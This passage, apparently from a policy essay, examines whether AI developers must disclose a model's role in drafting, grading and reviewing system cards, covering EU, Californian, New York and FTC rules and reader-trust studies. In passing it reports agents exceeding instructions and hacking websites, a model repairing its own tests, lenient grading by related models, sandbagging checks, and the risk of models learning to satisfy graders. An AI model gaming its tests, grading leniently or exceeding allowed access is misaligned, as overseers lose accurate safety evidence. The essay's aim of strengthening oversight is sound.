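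Fewer than half of Mohapatra and Pruthi's respondents wanted a disclosure to name the model. The researchers suggest this is because the few popular models have similar abilities. That explanation is reasonable when a model has corrected someone's grammar, but the name matters far more in a safety document, because readers need it to judge the risk of correlated errors.

ACM's rule on using AI in research could apply to safety documentation almost unchanged. It covers data analysis, testing and validating results, which include most of what models have done for Anthropic's system cards. Anthropic's account of how Opus 4.8 rated training transcripts is specific enough for a methods section. The passage on Opus 4.6 repairing its own tests is not, because ACM wants each use described in detail and Anthropic didn't say which tests the model had worked on. The Sonnet 5.5 summary's reference to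 "another AI model" would not satisfy even ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, which asks for little more than the tool's name and purpose.

ACM's exemption for writing is much harder to defend for a safety document. When a computer scientist lets a model draft a paper's discussion section, the evidence is usually in the same paper, so reviewers can compare the two. Readers of a system card can't see most of the evidence, and a rating such as "low" or "very low" may be the main finding. A developer could reasonably leave spelling corrections undisclosed because they are harmless. But condensing a chapter into an executive summary is a different task from copy-editing, even if the same tool does both.

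Policy submissions have more in common with position papers, since both consist mainly of argument. The NeurIPS organisers allowed AI in the research behind such papers but not in writing the text. They argued that fluent AI-generated prose can differ from what its authors meant, and that reviewers are left to check it. An official with forty consultation responses to read has the same problem. This is a good reason to disclose who drafted a submission but a weaker reason to ban AI drafting, because a company's lawyers and executives may check a submission line by line, and because the NeurIPS organisers were also trying to protect an overloaded review system.

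Using AI-text detectors to enforce disclosure would achieve little. A detector examines prose, so a card written entirely by people would pass even if a lenient model had produced every score in it. Detectors would also have trouble with a card's many quotations from models, which are AI-generated but belong there.

The NeurIPS appeals process is more promising. Authors under suspicion had to supply a version history that marked the paper before any AI edits, just after the most substantial AI edits, and at submission. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had verified the result. *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), a blog post by a future co-chair of an ACM conference who says that an AI wrote most of it, argues for going further by logging the entire research process, including prompts, failed runs and discarded results. A developer could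 hardly publish all that, but it could keep the three versions of each executive summary and let an outside evaluator inspect them. With those versions, Anthropic could have told readers whether a model or a person dropped "very" from the summary of the Fable 5 card.

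## What the law already requires

A developer usually breaks no law by leaving a model's help out of a system card, although an author who hides such help can have a paper rejected. The European Union has a labelling rule that seems to apply, but it exempts text that people have properly checked. Other laws in Europe and the United States set the contents of safety reports or forbid false statements in them, and these laws can indirectly cover a model's role in writing the reports.

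### The EU's labelling rule

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers AI-generated or AI-altered text published to inform people about "matters of public interest". Whoever uses the AI system must disclose that AI generated or altered the text. The duty does not apply if people have reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

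The European Commission (2026) explains the rule in guidelines dated 20 July. In a communication of the same date, the Commission approved the guidelines in draft and left formal adoption until translations were ready (European Commission, 2026). The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's courts could read the Act differently.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, did not delay this duty. It did delay a related duty in Article 50(2), which requires AI providers to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output. Only systems already on the market by 2 August got the extra four months, until 2 December 2026.

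Text published before 2 August needs no label, but text that a model wrote before then and a company published later does. The rule therefore doesn't cover the June card for Fable 5, but it may cover the September card for Fable 5.1.

### Applying the rule to a system card

The rule binds "deployers", which are people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes. Under the guidelines, a company that uses a system it built is both provider and deployer, as Anthropic would be if Claude drafted part of a system card. The rule also binds companies outside the EU if they foresee that people there will use the output, and Anthropic must foresee this when it posts a card on a public website.

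The Act's research exclusions are unlikely to cover a published system card. One exclusion is for systems built solely for scientific research. It doesn't fit a commercial model, and according to the guidelines it ends when anyone uses the output for another purpose. Another exclusion covers testing and development before a model's release. Staff write most of a system card during that period, but publishing it for customers is hard to describe as testing.

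The rule also requires that the model generated or manipulated the text, and drafting clearly qualifies. For lighter work, the best guide is a list in the guidelines, written for the machine-readable marks. It treats spelling, grammar and translation as standard editing, but requires marks for summaries and heavy paraphrases. If the same distinction applies here, changing a card's British spellings to American ones wouldn't trigger the rule, but condensing a chapter into the executive summary would.

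The rule concerns published text, so it mostly does not apply to grading, analysing results or building tests. A model may grade thousands of transcripts, but a person can write the sentence that reports the scores. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, also excludes short sequences of numbers, source code and output exchanged only between machines from the marking duty. Much of what a grader or a test-building model produces falls into these categories.

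A system card on an open website is clearly published, and the guidelines count public security, consumer safety and scientific developments as matters of public interest. The guidelines exempt product descriptions only if they make no claims about matters such as health or consumer safety. A system card makes many safety claims, so a developer would have difficulty claiming this exemption. The guidelines' examples of texts that need a label include AI-manipulated corporate reports on a listed company's website.

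A policy submission can fall outside the rule because the guidelines do not treat private professional correspondence as published. If the developer also posts the submission online, the rule applies as it does to a card. If only the ministry posts it, it is less clear who would have to label it.

The card needs a label unless it qualifies for the exemption, and most cards probably would. The guidelines define human review as "deliberate examination of the substance" by people who know the subject, and it must include checking the facts. A spelling check, a cursory approval or an automated review is not enough. In one example from the guidelines, AI-generated articles that another AI system reviews and a human editor checks only for grammar still need a label.

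Mythos 5's review of the Fable 5.1 card, however thorough, therefore could not qualify the card for the exemption by itself. Review by the colleagues who comment on Anthropic's drafts could, if they examined the substance. The editorial responsibility requirement is easier to meet, because a company can hold that responsibility and need only make its identity and contact details easy to find. The example in the guidelines closest to a system card is an AI-generated sustainability report on a listed company's website, which is exempt once professionals such as compliance staff have reviewed it.

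A developer can still lose the exemption after sign-off, because the guidelines treat a text as AI-generated if a model then changes its substance. A company that has a model shorten a card's summary after approving the card must label the text or, presumably, have someone review it again. Deloitte's staff made this kind of change when they used AI tools to shorten a case summary just before issuing their report.

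The exemption depends on whether people examined the text, so a review can meet that standard even if it misses errors. Once qualified staff have reviewed a chapter, the developer has no duty to tell readers that a model wrote it, or that the chapter assesses that same model.

Even when a label is required, readers learn little from it. The label must be clear and visible by the time they first see the text, but it only has to say that AI generated or manipulated the text. A voluntary code of practice on labelling, published in June 2026, offers companies an icon with the letters "AI". According to the European Commission, companies that sign the code can rely on it to show that they comply. They do not have to name the model or describe what people checked.

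The machine-readable marks might occasionally reveal that AI drafted an unlabelled passage. ContentGrip's *The EU AI Act made your agency's AI review process a legal question* mentions that Anthropic has begun putting such watermarks into text from newer Claude models. Outsiders could identify Claude's text if the watermark survived editing and they had a way to detect it, but they couldn't learn from it who graded the tests.

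Breaking the labelling rule can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities usually enforce the rule, but the EU's AI Office does so when a company uses a system built on its own general-purpose model. A developer that drafts safety documents with its own model would therefore be supervised by the same office that receives its confidential safety reports.

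### What safety reports must contain

Those confidential reports come under a different EU code, the July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. Before releasing one of the most powerful models, a signatory must send the AI Office a report on the model's risks. The report must explain how the signatory ran and scored its evaluations, and include samples of the model's inputs and outputs. It must also include any available reports from outside evaluators or, if there were none, justify their absence.

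A developer whose model graded the answers can hardly explain the scoring without mentioning the grader. Of these rules, the requirement to explain the scoring comes closest to making developers disclose a model's role in the findings, but the code does not require them to say who drafted the report. The explanation goes to the AI Office. The public gets at most a summary, which developers must publish only to the extent needed to assess or reduce serious risks.

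The AI Act requires developers of these models to document their evaluation methods, whether or not they sign the code. The Commission can also fine a developer that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. A developer that omits a model's role from its reply could therefore be fined for giving incomplete information, but only if the Commission has first made a request.

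California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires more public disclosure. It applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. "Catastrophic" means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The company can include these summaries in its system card.

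The developer must also publish a framework that explains how it assesses these risks and how it uses outside evaluators. The card has to mention METR's involvement if METR spends ten days testing for catastrophic risks, but no provision specifically requires the developer to mention Claude if Claude grades every transcript in the developer's own tests for the same risks.

California's law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer publishes a sabotage rate that it believes is correct but that is too low because a model graded the results leniently. Whether that belief was reasonable might depend on whether anyone had compared the model's grades with human judgments, especially if the developer had already published evidence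 that its models favour one another.

Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An outsider would struggle to notice an undisclosed grader, so the attorney general might have to learn of it from the developer's staff. The law protects certain safety employees who report violations.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in March 2026, it closely follows California's law, requiring published frameworks and reports on new models and banning materially false or misleading statements. Penalties can reach $3 million for repeated violations.

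The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter about testing methods. It would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, so the records would have had to identify any model that graded the answers. The amendments replaced most of that text with provisions modelled on California's.

### When silence is deceptive

General laws against deception can apply to any part of a safety document because they don't list required contents. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a policy it has followed since 1983, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

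The FTC distinguishes a half-truth from a pure omission. A company tells a half-truth when it leaves out a fact and its other statements are misleading without it. It makes a pure omission when it says nothing on the subject, which the FTC does not ordinarily treat as deceptive.

The search for sandbagging in Mythos Preview's transcripts shows where the line between a misleading statement and a pure omission might fall. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had scored 1,000 transcripts and that a researcher had followed up only the most suspicious. If it had written that "researchers reviewed 1,000 transcripts", that would have been misleading. "We found one case in 1,000 transcripts" would be harder to judge. Some readers would assume that people had read them all, but a regulator would probably need evidence that reasonable readers took it that way. A system card that doesn't mention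 who drafted it looks like a pure omission.

The FTC would also have to show that the missing fact was material. Someone choosing a chatbot for recipes is unlikely to care who graded its sabotage tests, but a bank that relies on the system card might. Mufarrige (2026), who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, has warned against giving buyers too much technical detail, saying the "nitty gritty" of internal combustion would probably overwhelm and confuse car buyers. A developer could use that argument to defend not disclosing who or what graded its tests. The argument would be less convincing from Anthropic, which has itself called using Opus 4.6 on its own tests a structural challenge.

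In a newer draft policy statement, the FTC argues that AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' output to serve undisclosed ideological aims. Such distortion may conflict with explicit or implicit claims about what the systems are good for. The draft is about AI products, not documents about them. But implicit claims matter for system cards too, because a developer that publishes a safety score implies that it measured the score competently.

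Other deception laws also tend to require more than silence. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a pure omission can't support a private claim under the main rule against misleading statements to investors, though a half-truth can. EU consumer law is stricter and bars traders from omitting material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed purchase. But it protects only consumers, and a system card's most important readers include companies and officials.

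In policy submissions to US federal agencies, federal criminal law forbids knowingly making materially false statements or concealing a material fact by a trick or scheme. Silence generally counts as concealment only if there was a duty to speak, and I know of no general duty to tell an agency that a model drafted a submission. A company that falsely told an agency its experts had written every word would risk violating this law.

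### The FTC investigation

The FTC is investigating several AI companies, but nothing it has said publicly shows that AI-written safety documents are part of the inquiry. An FTC spokesperson confirmed on 30 September that the agency was examining possible dangers to consumers from the companies' technology, but declined to say more (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). In the preceding months, companies had disclosed that their AI agents had exceeded instructions, gained access to the internet and hacked outside websites. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) links the investigation to scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents.

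According to CBS News and ABC News reports summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), the FTC opened an investigation in the summer into whether OpenAI and Anthropic had broken the FTC Act, including through unfair or deceptive acts. It also planned to request information from METR. Neither broadcaster described the specific conduct under examination. Washenko (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* that the agency had subpoenaed both companies by mid-October.

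An earlier FTC demand asked OpenAI for, among other things, everything it had told people about its products' limitations or risks, according to a law firm's note, Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*. That would include a system card. If the new subpoenas are similar, the FTC could compare a published card with internal records of how staff produced it, and might discover an undisclosed grader. An investigation would not by itself establish that the omission was illegal.

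### The White House accord

Technology leaders signed an agreement at the White House the day before the FTC confirmed its investigation. The agreement, which Ruberry (2026) calls self-regulatory in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, provides for outside auditors and minimum standards for companies' internal controls.

An agreement of this kind creates no legal duty to disclose a model's role, but the standards could limit or reveal that role without mentioning authorship. For example, they could require a person to approve any change a model makes to the software that tests it, or let auditors see the records of which model graded what. Auditors could then learn what a card leaves out, but the public would benefit only if they could publish it.

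The commitments are voluntary, but a company that publicly promises an audit and doesn't carry it out may have deceived its customers. The FTC could then use its ordinary powers to pursue the company.

### What may stay unsaid

For a developer deciding what to disclose, the present rules differ more by the model's role than by jurisdiction.

| Model's role | What the developer must say | What must be true | What it may usually leave out |
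|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Nothing, if the meaning stays the same | The edited claims | That a model edited the text |
| Drafting or condensing | In the EU, that the public text is AI-generated, unless people reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility | The text, and any claim about who wrote or checked it | After such a review, that a model wrote it |
| Analysing or grading | Under the EU code, how it scored its evaluations, but only to the AI Office | The findings, and any claim that people read the evidence | To the public, that a model did the work |
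| Building or repairing tests | Under the EU code, how it ran the evaluations, again only to the AI Office | Any description of how the tests worked | To the public, which tests the model changed |
| Reviewing | No specific duty | Any account of the review and its conclusions | That a model reviewed the draft |

The requirements under "must be true" have limits. California's ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk and excuses reasonable, good-faith mistakes. The FTC must show that a claim was likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them.

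A developer could thus have a model grade its own safety tests, draft the chapter about them and summarize that chapter. If qualified staff then reviewed the text and the card made no misleading claim about how they had worked, the developer could probably publish it without telling the public about the model's role. A developer that had signed the EU code would have to explain the grading to the AI Office, but customers and researchers who rely on the card would have no right to that explanation.

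## What readers learn from a disclosure and the case against requiring one

The law mostly doesn't require developers to disclose a model's role, so the case for disclosure depends on what readers would gain. A disclosure is informative if it changes a reader's estimate of how likely the document is to be wrong or in which direction it is likely to err, or if it shows the reader where to check.

The statement "AI was used" usually fails this test. Suppose, with invented figures, that one system card in ten has a material flaw. Nearly every developer uses AI for something, so the statement appears in 99% of flawed cards and 98% of sound ones. A reader who sees it should raise their estimate of the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 10.1%, and still does not know which pages to check.

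A developer might disclose that "a related model graded these 1,000 transcripts, and staff read 50 of them". Readers then know that the grader may share the assessed model's errors, that its mistakes may lean towards leniency, and that 950 verdicts depend on the grader alone. If staff chose the 50 at random and agreed with every verdict, the grader's error rate is probably below 6%, because a higher rate would usually have produced at least one disagreement. That is reassuring if the developer reports sabotage in 30% of transcripts, but not if it reports sabotage in 1%. If staff read only the 50 most suspicious transcripts, their agreement is no evidence about what the grader missed. The disclosure doesn't specify how staff chose the 50, but it gives readers enough information to know to ask.

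### Applying the test to each role

Editing rarely passes. A reader who learns that a model changed a card's spelling has no reason to doubt any particular claim.

Disclosing that a model drafted a text is useful mainly because it shows readers where to check. *When AI writes risk*, an article on corporate reporting from the Spanish business school Esade, warns that AI-drafted text can be fluent and easy to compare from year to year but reflect less of what has changed. It suggests asking whether the company's risks changed more than its description of them did. Someone who knows that a model drafted a section of a system card could compare it with the same section in the previous card, and read it more closely if the test results changed but the wording barely did.

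The case for disclosing AI use is clearer for grading and analysis, because readers often can't check the results any other way. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, argues that a good system card lets an outsider follow each step from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Grading comes at the start, so an error there affects every later step.

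When a model has built or repaired tests, the useful fact to disclose is which ones. Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.6 had worked on its own tests but did not identify them.

Disclosing that an AI reviewed a document tends to raise readers' confidence in it, which is unusual among disclosures of AI involvement. Readers may be reassured too much, since a model's approval means little without some idea of how often it misses flaws.

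### How people react to disclosed AI use

Most experiments on disclosure measure whether people trust the writer less, not whether they judge the text more accurately. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reported 13 experiments in which people judged someone who had disclosed using AI for a task. The experiments involved more than 5,000 participants, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), and trust fell in every one. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

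Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust, even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed the output. Trust also fell when disclosure was mandatory, but it fell furthest when a third party exposed the AI use.

In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann looked for the reason. Their experiment suggests that disclosure makes a person's way of working seem less normal, then makes the person seem less committed to the job, and finally less authentic. These are reasonable worries about a colleague or a job applicant, but they matter less to an official reading an Anthropic system card, who needs to know whether the reported sabotage rate is right.

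The amount of detail may matter too. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had people read short news articles with no notice, then with either a one-line notice or a detailed one, and analysed data from 34 participants. The one-line notice did not reduce trust, and the detailed notice reduced it only for lifestyle articles, where the average score fell from 9.9 to 9.2 out of 15. Participants said they would subscribe to the outlet after 50% of sessions with no notice, 44% with the one-line notice and 28% with the detailed one, although the overall drop fell just short of statistical significance.

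Prajod and colleagues also gave participants tokens that they could spend to see an article's source. Participants spent 0.31 tokens per article without a notice, 0.42 with a one-line notice and 0.46 with the detailed notice. This is the experiment's most encouraging result for safety documents, because a disclosure should prompt readers to check the evidence. However, participants said in interviews that they checked sources more often out of interest in the topic than out of distrust.

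Two studies come closer to system cards. In *How Stakeholders Perceive Generative AI in Sustainability Reports*, Brune and Hinsberger (2026) asked 96 people in Germany to judge corporate sustainability reports with different levels of AI involvement. Like system cards, these reports describe a company's own conduct to outsiders who can't easily check it. Participants found reports written jointly by people and AI as credible as human-written ones, but rated fully automated reports significantly lower.

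The other study, *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), recruited 69 people with training in machine learning or statistics, most of whom had or were pursuing a doctorate. They read abstracts of machine-learning papers in three versions: the original, one that a model had edited, and one that a model had written from the full paper. Some participants knew which version they were reading, while others had to guess. Those who guessed were right 35 times out of 98, about what chance would produce.

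On a scale from −2 to 2, readers who knew how the abstracts were written rated their trust in the human-written ones at 0.78, compared with 0.38 among readers who had to guess. The ratings were 0.83 and 0.28 for the edited abstracts, and almost equal, at 0.54 and 0.51, for the fully AI-written ones. In 18 of their 32 guesses about human-written abstracts, the guessers thought a model had been involved, so disclosure may have helped partly by settling such doubts. But the sample was small, and Akpinar and colleagues tested whether each average differed from zero, which is weaker evidence than directly comparing the two groups.

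Anyone who asks an AI model to assess a 319-page card depends on how the model treats a disclosure. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to the ICLR conference, changed only the statement on AI use, and collected 23,652 reviews from six AI reviewers. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any reviewer's ratings. Three of the six gave significantly lower ratings, by between 0.1 and 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, when the statement said an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. All six gave lower ratings when it said an AI had done everything. Those reductions ranged from 0.2 to 4.1 points, but that statement was also the only one about AI use in which the authors did not accept responsibility.

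### How far the results apply to safety documents

Readers penalize disclosed AI authorship most heavily and consistently in writing where they value the person behind the words. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports 16 experiments in which 27,000 participants judged creative writing, and the researchers could hardly reduce the penalty. Few people read a risk report for its author's voice, so the penalty there may be smaller.

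Expertise in AI probably reduces the loss of trust that follows disclosure but doesn't eliminate it. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) cites research in which people who knew more about AI tended to see its use as pragmatic, while others were more likely to see it as a sign of incompetence or laziness. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, a positive view of technology only slightly reduced the loss of trust, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025). Not all readers of system cards are experts, and a journalist or a business customer may react much as the participants in the news experiment did.

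None of these studies tested the most important disclosure, which is that a model graded the evidence behind a safety claim. The closest case is the professor who used AI for grading, but there the students' own marks were at stake. The experiments also generally kept the quality of the work the same, so any fall in trust was a mistake by the reader. In a system card, the choice of grader can affect the quality of the findings. If a model related to the one being assessed scored the transcripts leniently and nobody checked the scores, readers should trust those scores less. A better experiment would give readers both sound and flawed reports and measure whether disclosure helped them tell the two apart.

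### When readers and writers want disclosure

Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave each of 727 US adults a short scenario about AI-assisted writing and asked whether disclosure was necessary. Participants who imagined themselves as the writer had 79.7% lower odds of saying yes than those who imagined themselves as the reader. For example, if 80% of readers said yes, about 45% of writers would.

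Readers cared about how much the model had contributed. Their odds of wanting disclosure were about 2.6 times as high if the writer had used the model's text almost unchanged, and about half as high if the writer could have produced similar work without it. The writer's effort had no significant effect, and neither did the purpose of the text, whether to teach, to entertain or to let readers evaluate the writer.

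Readers and writers disagreed most when the model had taken the lead. According to the coefficients that Fang and colleagues report, the gap almost disappeared when the writer had steered the model closely. Close steering made disclosure seem less necessary to readers and, if anything, more necessary to writers. If AI developers' staff think like these writers, they will see the least need for disclosure in the cases where readers want it most. The scenarios were hypothetical and didn't include technical reports, but the results suggest that a developer shouldn't leave the decision to whoever used the model.

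### The case against requiring disclosure

Leysen and colleagues give a good argument for ignoring how a document was made. They compare AI use to the division of labour in a laboratory. A reviewer should judge the data, the code and the analysis, and shouldn't mark a paper down because a student did the work instead of a professor. Double-blind review hides authors' names for the same reason. By this reasoning, a developer owes readers an accurate document and a person who answers for it, but doesn't have to tell them how the document was made.

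This objection holds for text that readers can check against published evidence, but readers of a system card rarely see the transcripts behind a score. When a model grades those transcripts, it is part of the measurement, and readers need to know how accurate it is. A sign-off shows who is responsible for an error, but not where errors are likely. Accuracy does matter more than origin, and a developer that published how often its grader disagreed with people would help readers more than one that only named the model. But it can hardly publish that figure without disclosing that a model did the grading.

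Another objection is that everyone now uses AI, so a label would not distinguish one developer from another. Leysen and colleagues read 160 ICLR statements and found none saying that AI had not been used. If every system card carried the same notice, readers would learn almost nothing from it.

The objection succeeds against a general notice of AI use, but not against a description of what the AI did. Leysen and colleagues could still sort 159 of the 160 statements by the AI's most extensive role: help with writing in 61 papers, code in 37, research in another 37, and research work largely on its own in 24. Some statements were too vague to place with confidence, such as "Assist with writing this paper", which could mean correcting the grammar or producing the text. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, calls a bare statement of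 AI use "often true but weak".

If every developer used models to write safety documentation, and readers came to assume this, readers might also penalise developers little for disclosing it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites evidence that readers penalise AI-written text when they believe that only some of the texts around it are AI-written.

Critics can also argue that a required disclosure would become boilerplate. It would lengthen system cards, which are already too long for most readers, and Samadi warns that length "can create its own opacity". People soon start copying a required paragraph, as they did in 95 ICLR submissions, and some readers ignore it. Prajod and colleagues put their notices at the top of each article and told participants to read them, yet six of the 40 people they recruited missed or skipped at least one. Some participants compared the detailed notice to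 the cookie statements that people accept without reading.

This is a strong argument against adding a long statement to every section, but a weak one against adding a sentence next to the result it concerns. "Claude Opus 4.8 read each transcript" takes up no more room than a vague phrase such as "we reviewed the transcripts". A link may be enough for further detail. Eight of the 11 participants who preferred Prajod and colleagues' one-line notice suggested a version that readers could expand.

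A fairer complaint is that people who disclose AI use are penalised, while those who stay silent usually aren't. In experiments described in a University of Michigan article, with more than 1,300 participants, people thought less of the sender of a personal message when they knew that AI had written it. Most of those who were told nothing about the source never considered that it might be AI, so senders who didn't disclose avoided the penalty. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins surveyed 547 people and found that they considered disclosure important but still penalised it. Even a small penalty can matter in a competition. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers based on one AI reviewer's ratings. With the reviewers that rated papers significantly lower when told an agent had written them, disclosure caused 8 to 18% of accepted papers to be rejected, in addition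 to those that a second review would have rejected anyway.

AI developers compete for customers who read these documents, so a company that describes its lenient grader may look worse than a rival that uses an equally lenient one and doesn't mention it. The risk of exposure gives the rival some reason to be honest, but outsiders rarely find a hidden grader. If every developer had to disclose, readers would probably still trust them somewhat less, as Schilke and Reimann found with mandatory disclosure, but no company would gain an advantage by keeping quiet. The objection therefore holds against a voluntary system and is a good argument for requiring every developer to disclose.

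A label can also become an excuse. A developer might disclose that AI helped with a report and later dismiss a wrong figure as a typical model error, or its staff might check the report less carefully because they have warned the reader. No experiment described here measured either effect. Leaving out the label doesn't prevent excuses, though, since Deloitte blamed its AI tools only after someone else had found the invented references. The developer should accept responsibility for the whole document in the same place that it describes the model's role, because a label without that commitment does readers more harm than good.

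The last objection concerns confidentiality. Exact grading instructions could show an attacker what a monitor overlooks. If the instructions ended up in a later model's training data, that model might learn to satisfy the grader instead of behaving well. Detailed records of drafts and prompts could reveal unreleased products or a customer's business. These risks are good reasons to withhold some prompts and logs from the public, but they don't justify hiding that a related model did the grading or how many transcripts people read, because neither fact would help an attacker much. Outside evaluators could see the withheld material under a confidentiality agreement.

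### Four policies compared

The objections apply very differently to the four policies a developer or regulator might choose. The entries on trust are the least certain because they are based on other kinds of writing.

| Policy | What readers learn | Likely effect on trust | Length and effort | Risk to confidential methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | Nothing about the model's role | No loss unless someone exposes it, then a larger one | None | None |
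| General notice | Almost nothing, because nearly every developer could print it | A small loss or none with expert readers, perhaps more with others | One sentence | None |
| Roles that affect findings | Which results depend on a model, how they might be wrong and where to check | Some loss, ideally where people checked the results least | A sentence or two beside each affected result | Low, if sensitive prompts stay private |
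| Full record for every section | All of this, and how the prose developed | Unknown, though long notices did worst in the news experiment | Heavy for staff and readers | High if public |

A general notice is the worst option, because it may reduce readers' trust in the developer while giving them almost nothing to act on. A label under the EU's rule for AI-generated text can be this kind of notice. Saying nothing at least doesn't give readers the impression that they have been informed. It is defensible when all of a document's evidence is public, but few safety documents meet that condition.

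A full record would tell readers the most if they read it. Xexéo proposes describing each section, or even each paragraph, by the kind of text involved, how the AI generated it and how people evaluated it, with optional details on intent, control and the surviving prompts and drafts. Such a record would answer many questions about a disputed executive summary, but it would also make the important roles hard to find among hundreds of trivial ones. It is more useful to an outside evaluator who can search it when a result looks odd.

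Disclosing the AI roles that affect findings holds up best against the objections. It is informative, adds little length and can leave out sensitive prompts. Its weakness is that someone must decide which roles count. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose sorting tasks by how necessary their survey respondents thought disclosure was. Disclosure would be mandatory for generating synthetic data, developing theories and proposing hypotheses, but only recommended for drafting, coding and analysing data. That is too lax for a system card, where the code may run the safety tests and the analysis may determine which transcripts anyone reads.

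Drafting is the hardest case. A model that condenses a chapter into an executive summary changes no finding, so a narrow disclosure policy would not cover this use. But many readers see only the summary, and a missing caveat can mislead them as badly as a wrong score. Developers should therefore also disclose when a model drafted passages whose wording readers would rely on to judge the risk. Such passages could make up most of a policy submission.

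## How to write a disclosure statement and how to judge one

Once a developer decides to disclose the AI roles that affect its findings, it has to collect the facts and write them up usefully. Suppose a developer is about to release a model called Heron 4 with a 200-page system card. Its previous model, Heron 3, edited every section of the card and drafted two of them, the executive summary and a section on cyberattacks. Heron 3 also graded 10,000 transcripts from sabotage tests and reviewed the near-final draft. Staff rechecked 200 of the grades and overturned 12.

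### From the log to the correction

The developer should begin by logging what its models do during the work. Reconstructing the record just before publication is easier but unreliable. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites an experiment in which people wrote alone, with AI, or with a mixture of the two. A week later, they often misremembered which ideas and sentences were their own, especially after mixed work.

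Software can keep the log automatically, or staff can make notes. An automatic log captures routine uses that staff might not think worth reporting, but it doesn't record why someone used the model or what they did with the output. The developer probably needs both. The test software can store the model version, prompt and date with every grade, and staff can write a line whenever a model drafts or shortens a passage. Some academics whom Ahmetoglu and colleagues consulted worried that logging would turn disclosure into a way to monitor authors. That worry matters less at a company like Anthropic, which already monitors how its staff use its models.

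Someone then sorts the log by role and section. Editing can have one line for the whole card, because listing it by section would repeat the same line about spelling dozens of times. Drafting and grading need section numbers so that readers learn, for example, that Heron 3 drafted the summary, rather than only that it drafted something.

Deciding which uses to leave out is difficult. Xexéo describes a proposal by Resnik and Hosseini to require disclosure only when AI use is intentional, significant and relevant to evaluating the work. This keeps statements short, but staff will disagree about what is significant. A stricter test is whether the model's change could alter a claim's meaning. If Heron 3 shortened "in English-language tests, Heron 4 rarely deceived users" to "Heron 4 rarely deceived users", that would count as drafting, even if someone had asked only for a light edit.

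The next step is to name the model that helped and explain how it is related to the assessed model. An exact version lets an outsider with access repeat the work, while a family name such as "Heron" could cover a dozen models. If the helper is an unreleased model that the developer doesn't want to announce, the developer can write "an unreleased model built on the same base as Heron 4", which withholds the name but lets readers see why the two might make the same mistakes.

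The developer should also state what the model could see. Heron 3 read the whole transcript of each sabotage test but not Heron 4's private reasoning, so it could have mistaken deliberate sabotage for an accident. When it reviewed the card, it saw only the draft, so it could notice a contradiction between two chapters but not a worrying result that staff had left out of both. Readers would learn more from the full prompts, but the developer might publish only a summary of a sensitive grading prompt.

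After describing what people checked, the developer names who signs off. A named person can answer questions and has a strong reason to read the card before signing it. But nobody can personally verify 200 pages, and the person may leave the company. An office or committee lasts longer, but each member can assume that somebody else read the card. One solution is for a senior person to sign the whole card and for each chapter to name the expert who checked it.

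The last step is to publish corrections. Suppose that three weeks after release, a customer notices that the executive summary doesn't say the deception tests ran only in English. Staff had compared every sentence of the summary with the results, and every sentence was true, but Heron 3 had left out the qualification. The developer could replace the file without notice, list the change, or list the change and explain its cause. Explaining the cause takes longer and may be embarrassing, but it warns readers that the other section Heron 3 drafted may have similar omissions. If the log doesn't show the cause, the developer should say so.

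### Counting what people checked

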